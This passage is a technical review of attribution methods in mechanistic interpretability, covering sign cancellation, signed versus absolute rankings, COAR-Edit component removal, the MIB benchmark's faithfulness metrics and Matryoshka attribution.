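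Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, measured how often a score's sign depends on the sample. They used attribution patching and integrated gradients to score connections between components on ten samples of data from the same task. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of connections in GPT-2 on the names task and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

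To remove such connections, they resample the data ten times with replacement and keep a connection only if a confidence interval for its average score lies entirely on one side of a threshold. The interval is the average ± 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation of the score across the resamples. But σ already estimates the score's standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about three times too narrow. With a threshold of zero, more than half of the connections with no real effect would pass. The idea is sound, but the interval should be the average ± 1.96σ.

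A score's sign may change between samples because of noise, or because the connection helps on some sentences and hurts on others and the samples contain different mixtures of the two. We can distinguish these cases using scores for individual inputs, but not using an average.

### How averaging cancels signs

Suppose two components have these scores on four sentences:

| Component | Scores on four sentences | Average score | Average absolute score |
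|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

P's effect is four times as large as Q's on every sentence, but its average is zero. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't help, because the signs have already cancelled. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, averages the scores over 500 pairs of inputs and then ranks components by the absolute value of the average, which would put Q above P.

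Taking absolute values before averaging would rank P first, but it also inflates the averages of components with noisy scores. If a component has no real effect and its estimated scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2, its average absolute score is about 1.6, well above Q's. It is safer to report the average score along with the share of inputs on which the score is positive.

The amount of cancellation depends on what a researcher averages over. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares signed and absolute sums of connection scores over token positions in five models and finds that only 7% to 13% of the absolute total cancels. Cancellation between different inputs could be larger. In Wang's 410M model on the modular rules, removing both writers and cancellers lowered the average R by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 points, so many prompts must have moved opposite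 to the average.

### Net, positive and absolute totals

Positive and negative contributions from different components also offset each other within a single prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the predicted token's logit into the direct contributions of individual MLP neurons and attention channels (the individual numbers in a head's output). Across 18 models, the negative contributions totaled a median of seven times the net contribution. In the main model, which Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, they totaled 20 times the net.

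This makes the question "how many components does the prediction need?" depend heavily on the total. Suppose three components contribute 4, 3 and 3, a hundred others contribute 0.5 each, and another hundred contribute −0.5 each. The net is 10, the positive contributions add up to 60, and the absolute values add up to 110. Reaching 90% takes 3 components with the net as the total, 91 with the positive total and 181 with the absolute total. Oskin's median counts over 115 predictions show the same pattern on a larger scale, out of 46,080 components:

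| Total used | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

Oskin argues for using the net score because the opposing contributions mostly reflect how the network carries and organises information, rather than a decision against the token. To test this, Oskin compared places where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different next tokens. Removing eight components that promoted the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of cases. Removing eight that suppressed the losing token made that token win in only 8% to 26% of cases, and Oskin reports that the same would happen with any other token.

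This is evidence against small groups of components that suppress a particular competing prediction, but it does not conflict with copy suppression. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels, so removing eight components could easily leave a suppressing head mostly intact.

The figure of 53 is the number of components, ranked from the largest positive contribution down, at which the running total first reaches 90% of the net. Continuing down the list would raise the total to about 21 times the net before the negative contributions brought it back down. The other components' contributions are therefore not individually negligible, but they mostly cancel.

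The ratio of opposing to net contributions also depends on the choice of components. Merging a head's channels into one component leaves the net contribution unchanged, but positive and negative contributions within the head cancel out. Using whole heads and MLP blocks as components would therefore almost certainly give a ratio lower than seven.

A component's direct contribution differs from the effect of ablating it. When Oskin removed the top 4, 16 or 64 components, the logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because of self-repair.

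### Ranking by signed or absolute score

A signed ranking orders components from the most positive score to the most negative, so the components that most support the answer come first. An absolute ranking puts the largest effects first, whether positive or negative. If four components score 3, −2.5, 1 and 0.5, the top two are those with 3 and 1 in the signed ranking and those with 3 and −2.5 in the absolute ranking. If the effects are additive, removing the components with 3 and 1 lowers the output by 4, while removing those with 3 and −2.5 lowers it by only 0.5.

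The evidence favours signed scores for finding the components that produce an answer. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) compares ranking heads by signed score with ranking them by absolute score, on 15 combinations of model and task. One test measures how much performance is lost when the top heads are corrupted, and the other measures how much remains when all the other heads are corrupted. With scores from patching one head at a time, the signed ranking got 0.64 on the first test and 0.59 on the second, while the absolute ranking got 0.56 and 0.50. With attribution patching, the gap on the first test was wider, at 0.56 for the signed ranking and 0.39 for the absolute.

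Part of this advantage comes from how the tests are scored: a ranking does better if the output is high when its top heads are kept and low when they are removed. This is less of a problem for Oskin's comparison, which also accounts for side effects by dividing the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all the other logits. With 16 components removed, this ratio was 5.1 for the signed ranking and 2.9 for the absolute one.

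Absolute scores are most useful when the aim is to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its uncertainty and its mistakes. An account of the names task with that aim should include head 10.7, but a signed ranking puts it near the bottom. Absolute scores also help to shortlist components when the signs are uncertain. Name mover 9.6 is near the bottom of the signed noising ranking, but an absolute ranking would keep it among the heads with large effects. With integrated gradients, the signed ranking in *Slaying the Hydra* had a higher average than the absolute ranking on the first test (0.51 against 0.44), but its worst result was lower (−0.03 against 0.13).

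But when Wang ranked heads by the absolute effect of mean ablation, the top-20 lists for the hierarchical rules contained 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers. For the modular rules, they contained 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers. A researcher who ignored the signs could have mistaken the heads in the hierarchical lists for the ones that solve the task.

Nikankin and colleagues tried a compromise, filling a fixed share of the circuit with the connections that have the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute value. Compared with ranking by absolute value alone, this brought the circuit's behaviour closer to the full model's in three of six combinations of model and task, and moved it further away in the other three. The best share varied by task, so it has to be tuned for each one.

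## Tests that act on the ranking: keeping or removing components

A researcher can test a ranking of components by removing those at one end and checking that the output moves in the predicted direction, or by keeping only the top components and checking whether the behaviour survives. Both tests use small, deliberately chosen sets of components, which random ablations rarely sample.

### Removing filters with COAR-Edit

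Shah and colleagues turned their regression coefficients into an editing procedure, COAR-Edit. It tries to change a classifier's output on some target examples, such as pictures of one class, while leaving the output on reference examples alone. It involves no training:

1. Compute the coefficients of all components for every target and reference example.
2. For each component, compare its average coefficient in the two groups with a t-statistic.
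3. To raise the output on the target examples, ablate the k components with the most negative t-statistics. To lower it, ablate the k with the most positive.

The t-statistic is

τ = (target mean − reference mean) / √(target variance / number of targets + reference variance / number of references)

Suppose a filter's coefficients average −0.04 over 10 target images, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0 over 50 reference images, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then τ is −0.04/0.0099, or about −4, and the filter is a good candidate for removal.

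A negative τ does not guarantee a negative coefficient. A filter whose coefficient averages 0.01 on the targets and 0.05 on the references also gets a negative τ, although removing it would slightly lower the target output. The procedure relies on differences between groups of examples, which has the advantage that an error in the zero point of the coefficients cancels if it is the same for both groups.

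These are the main results from 2024:

| Model and aim | Components removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% on that class | 20% |
| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, help the worst group | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 on CelebA, help the worst group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| ResNet-18 with a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% on images with the trigger | 84% |
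| CLIP, resist misleading text in images | 300 of 82,944 | 51% on altered images | 89% |

Forgetting "chain-link fence" took 10 images of the class and 50 reference images, and it preserved the classifier's overall accuracy. The edit also worked on sketches and other unusual pictures of the same classes.

In Waterbirds, the classifier distinguishes waterbirds from land birds and does worst on waterbirds pictured on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it identifies blond hair and does worst on blond men. For the planted trigger, Shah and colleagues added a small blue square to half the "airplane" training images, so the classifier learned to predict "airplane" for any image with the square. CLIP classifies images by matching them to text, and pasting a label such as "taxi" over a household object often makes it misclassify the object.

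COAR-Edit can also target a single image. Removing three filters corrected the prediction for one image from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set this way, with one edit per image and a median loss of at most 0.2% in overall accuracy. Removing filters at the positive end of the ranking instead made the classifier misclassify images it had classified correctly.

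### What the edits show about signs

Removing components from either end of the ranking moved the output in the predicted direction, which is good evidence that the largest coefficients have the right sign. The evidence is stronger because the edited networks were nearly intact. Shah and colleagues fitted the ResNet-50 coefficients with 1,136 filters removed in each trial, but the edit for "chain-link fence" removed only eight. A coefficient could have had one sign in the heavily damaged networks and the opposite sign in the nearly intact one, but for these eight filters that evidently did not happen often enough to make the edit fail.

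The trigger experiment is the most convincing because the targets and references were the same ten images with and without the blue square, so everything else in the pictures cancels in the comparison. After the edit, accuracy on images without the square changed by at most one percentage point, and the correlation between outputs on the two versions of an image rose from 0.41 to 0.92. The CLIP edit is also a hard test because Shah and colleagues chose the components using synthetic text, and the edit raised accuracy on photographs with real labels from 54% to 86%.

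The CelebA result is harder to interpret. The edit reduced overall accuracy by 5 points, while average accuracy over the four groups (blond or not, male or female) rose from 84% to 90%, a total gain of about 24 points across the groups. Since accuracy on blond men rose by at least 38 points, the other three groups must have lost roughly 14 between them. A general shift towards answering "blond" could produce much of this pattern without removing anything specific to men. Such a shift is a less likely explanation for the Waterbirds result, because overall accuracy did not fall there.

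None of the edits removed much more than 1% of the components, so they provide no evidence about the signs of the rest. Even among the 210 filters removed for Waterbirds, dozens could have had the wrong sign if the others outweighed them. Single-image edits are also vulnerable to noise. With one target image, the target variance in the t-statistic is zero, so the formula does not account for error in that image's own coefficients.

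The sizes of the coefficients also remain largely untested. For Waterbirds, CelebA and CLIP, Shah and colleagues used validation accuracy to choose how many components to remove. This is a reasonable way to build an edit, but it uses the coefficients only to rank the components. A stricter test would use them to predict how much the margin will rise after 50, 100 or 200 removals. They also did not try the same edits with single-ablation effects, which might have found many of the same filters.

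### Localisation and editing

A successful removal does not imply that localisation helps with every kind of edit. Shah and colleagues discuss a conflicting result by Hase and colleagues (2023), who used denoising to find which layers of a language model seemed to carry a fact, then rewrote weights at different layers to replace the fact with a new one. The size of a layer's denoising effect did not predict how well rewriting that layer would work.

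Shah and colleagues see their own edits as support for the opposite view, along with experiments in which some localisation methods found information that other researchers had planted in known weights. But the two results are compatible. COAR-Edit sets weights to zero, which is the intervention whose effects its coefficients predict, whereas rewriting a fact is a different intervention from restoring an activation. A layer that normally carries a fact may be hard to rewrite cleanly, and a layer that does not carry it may still be able to override what the others supply. Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the best way to edit a model.

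A score can therefore work well for choosing which components to remove but poorly for choosing which to rewrite. Anyone who wants to use a ranking for a new kind of edit has to test it on that kind of edit.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Keeping only the top components is a more demanding test than removing them, because the kept set has to produce the behaviour alone. The results also depend on how researchers measure success. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the measurement often change a circuit's score significantly.

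*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to standardise the test. It covers the names task, arithmetic, school science questions and multiple-choice questions about colours, using GPT-2 small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual partner, so the interventions are the same for all methods.

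A method assigns a score to each component, or to each connection between components. The benchmark keeps the top share k, replaces everything else with its value on the partner prompt, and measures m, the logit of the original prompt's answer compared with that of the partner's answer. Then

faithfulness = (m with the top k kept − m with everything replaced) / (m of the full model − m with everything replaced)

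The result is 0 if the kept components recover nothing and 1 if they match the full model. It can also exceed 1. The benchmark repeats this for ten values of k, from 0.1% to 100%, so that no method benefits from a lucky choice of size. It summarises the curve in two ways:

- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

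Mueller and colleagues split faithfulness into two metrics, CPR and CMD, because researchers had been using it for two purposes. CPR is for finding the components that help with a task, and CMD is for finding every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones.

### How CPR and CMD treat negative components

Suppose that four components add 3, 2, 1 and −2.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.5, and that their effects are additive. With equal steps from no components to all four, three orders give these results:

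| Order in which components are kept | Faithfulness after 1, 2, 3 and 4 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed: 3, 2, 1, −2.5 | 0.86, 1.43, 1.71, 1 | 1.13 | 0.45 |
| Absolute: 3, −2.5, 2, 1 | 0.86, 0.14, 0.71, 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Mixed: 3, 2, −2.5, 1 | 0.86, 1.43, 0.71, 1 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

CPR is highest when the negative component comes last, as intended. The absolute order correctly ranks the negative component as the second most important, but its CMD is no better than the signed order's. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly gives a negative component a large absolute score puts it in the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. The mixed order has the best CMD because its positive and negative contributions happen to balance sooner. A low CMD is therefore evidence that the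 kept sets behave like the model, but not that every component is ranked correctly.

The example also suggests why Nikankin and colleagues got better results by filling part of a circuit with positive connections and the rest by absolute value. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. The mixed method, which also drops connections with unstable signs, had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the names task. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than an integrated-gradients baseline at 0.14. The best CPR on the names task in GPT-2 small, 2.43, came from averaging the scores of four methods.

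The published results show how much the treatment of signs matters. On the names task in GPT-2 small, the integrated-gradients baseline has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03. One set of circuits cannot produce both, because if faithfulness averages 1.85, its average distance from 1, which is the CMD, must be at least 0.85. Most likely, the evaluation ranks components by signed attribution score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The same attribution scores can then produce two quite different circuits, one that exaggerates the behaviour and one that reproduces it.

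Neither metric measures whether a circuit contains the right parts, since nobody knows the right parts of an ordinary language model. Mueller and colleagues therefore also trained a small model to perform the names task with a known circuit. On that model, attribution patching with mean replacement found the true connections slightly better than integrated gradients over the inputs, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.71. But on the names task in ordinary models, the same method had a far worse CMD than integrated gradients. This suggests that the method that better finds the true connections does not always achieve higher faithfulness, though one small trained model is limited evidence.

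### Matryoshka attribution

If the aim is to find sets of components that work when everything else is replaced, a method can optimise for that directly. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns an ordering of the components by gradient descent. Its name comes from Russian nesting dolls, because each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. All scores start at zero, and each training step works as follows:

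1. Draw a random number k between 1 and N − 1, where N is the number of components, and a random pair of prompts.
2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1 by applying the sigmoid function to its score plus a constant c. Choose c so that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt. Set each component's activation to a mixture of the value it computes and its value on the partner prompt, in proportion to its weight.
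4. Calculate the logit difference and adjust the scores by gradient descent to increase it.

For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Every weight rises with k, so a single set of scores gives a circuit of every size. Earlier mask-learning methods usually added a penalty to control the circuit's size, and researchers had to train a new mask for each size.

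On the official leaderboard, the version that scores connections has an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%.

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits' logit difference was, on average over circuit sizes, 5.6 times that of the full model. By the same reasoning as before, their CMD must be at least 4.6. These circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does, largely because they leave out connections that oppose it. They therefore score well on CPR but do not describe how the model normally behaves.

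### Problems with CPR

Arora and colleagues criticise their own main metric for two reasons. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide low faithfulness at others. Second, the sizes tested are closely spaced among small circuits, but the area is calculated on a linear scale. Circuits with at least 10% of the components therefore account for 90% of the area, and very small circuits hardly affect the score. Even a random order scores about 0.25, because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 between the last two sizes.

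Their alternative, compactness, is the share of prompts for which the circuit prefers the right answer to the partner's answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale. It cannot exceed 1, and small circuits count as much as large ones. These are averages over the 12 combinations of model and task in the validation data, with attention heads and MLP blocks as components:

| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
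|---|---|---|
| Denoising, one component at a time | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Attribution patching | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Noising, one component at a time | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka attribution's large lead over integrated gradients in CPR almost disappears in compactness, and for connections it reverses. Its average CPR is 6.59, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients, but its compactness score is 0.83, compared with 0.93. Training with small values of k more often raises its compactness score to about 0.92. Much of the method's advantage therefore comes from making circuits' outputs more extreme rather than from finding smaller circuits that still give the right answer.

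Denoising did hardly better than a random order, even though it clearly identifies the name movers in GPT-2 small. This is probably because a restored activation was computed from clean earlier layers, whereas a kept component in the benchmark has to compute its activation from earlier components that mostly carry values from the partner prompt. A name mover contributes little without the heads that direct it. Exact single effects also failed to identify small working sets in Dhawan's fly model.

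None of these comparisons includes regression on random ablations. The omission is unfortunate because regression beat single ablation when Kim and colleagues restored heads in vision-language models, and because its coefficients could be fitted on runs in which most components are replaced.

### How the order depends on the training objective

Arora and colleagues also trained their method with other loss functions on ten tasks. With the negative logit difference as the loss, the average CPR was 1.67. With CMD as the loss, it was 0.96, close to 1, the value for circuits that match the full model. Compactness was 0.52 in both cases. Depending on the loss, the same method can thus produce orderings that exaggerate the same model's behaviour or reproduce it, while the resulting circuits choose the right answer equally often.

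The order also depends on whether the intervention keeps or removes the top components. Arora and colleagues trained one version to preserve the original answer when everything below the top k is replaced, and another to produce the partner's answer when the top k are replaced. Each version outperformed the other on the test it was trained for. Redundancy would explain both this result and the gap between faithfulness and completeness in the vision-language models.

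The replacement value also affects the results. When Arora and colleagues replaced activations with zeros in both training and testing, Matryoshka attribution still did well, but gradient methods that had been strong with values from the partner prompt did much worse. Among these gradient methods, AttnLRP, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards through attention and other operations, did much better than the expected gradients method, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path. Zeroing is often a larger change than switching between two similar prompts, so a slope has to stay accurate over a longer distance. This may explain the drop, but it would not explain why AttnLRP's performance fell less.

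They had to adjust compactness for this test because the two kinds of ablation lead to different scores. A fully patched model reliably ranks the partner's answer higher, so it scores about 0, while a fully zeroed model chooses between the two answers at chance, so it scores about 0.5.

### Whether a learned score measures contribution

The leading score in a learned ordering belongs to the component that the method would keep first. It does not follow that a component with twice the score contributes twice as much. In each step of ordinary gradient descent,

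change in score ∝ slope of the component's weight × (component's effect − average effect)

where the effect is an estimate of how much keeping more of that component would raise the logit difference, and the average gives more influence to components near the cutoff for the current k. The scores always add up to zero, so a component with a score of zero is an average one, not one that does nothing.

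After the first step, the sizes of the scores are still informative, because Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores are then proportional to a version of integrated gradients with the average subtracted. Later steps weaken this connection because each update depends on which components already score highly.

The optimiser can remove information about effect size, starting with the first step. Arora and colleagues mostly used Adam, a form of gradient descent that divides each update by the recent size of the gradient plus a small constant. With the usual tiny constant, the first update depends only on the gradient's sign, so a component whose effect is always 10 above average gets the same increase as one whose effect is always 0.01 above average. This did little harm when the components were heads and blocks, but with individual neurons the ordering lost compactness until Arora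 and colleagues used a much larger constant.

Redundancy can make even the order misleading. Suppose the output is twice the larger of A's and B's weights, and a third component, C, does nothing. Once A's weight is slightly larger than B's, only changes to A affect the output, so A's score rises while B's and C's fall together. B then looks as useless as C, though it can do everything A does. A regression on random ablations would give A and B the same coefficient.

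Learning over many circuit sizes has an advantage when the intact network hides a component's function. For example, integrated gradients and noising both rank name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 small near the bottom on the names task, but Matryoshka attribution and other learned masks rank it highly. This is probably because much of their training takes place with many of the compensating later heads replaced. The learned ordering, like the other methods, puts the backup name mover 11.2 near the bottom.

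The faithfulness curve can recover effect sizes. The change in faithfulness from adding a component to the circuit measures the sign and size of that component's effect, but only in combination with the components ranked above it.
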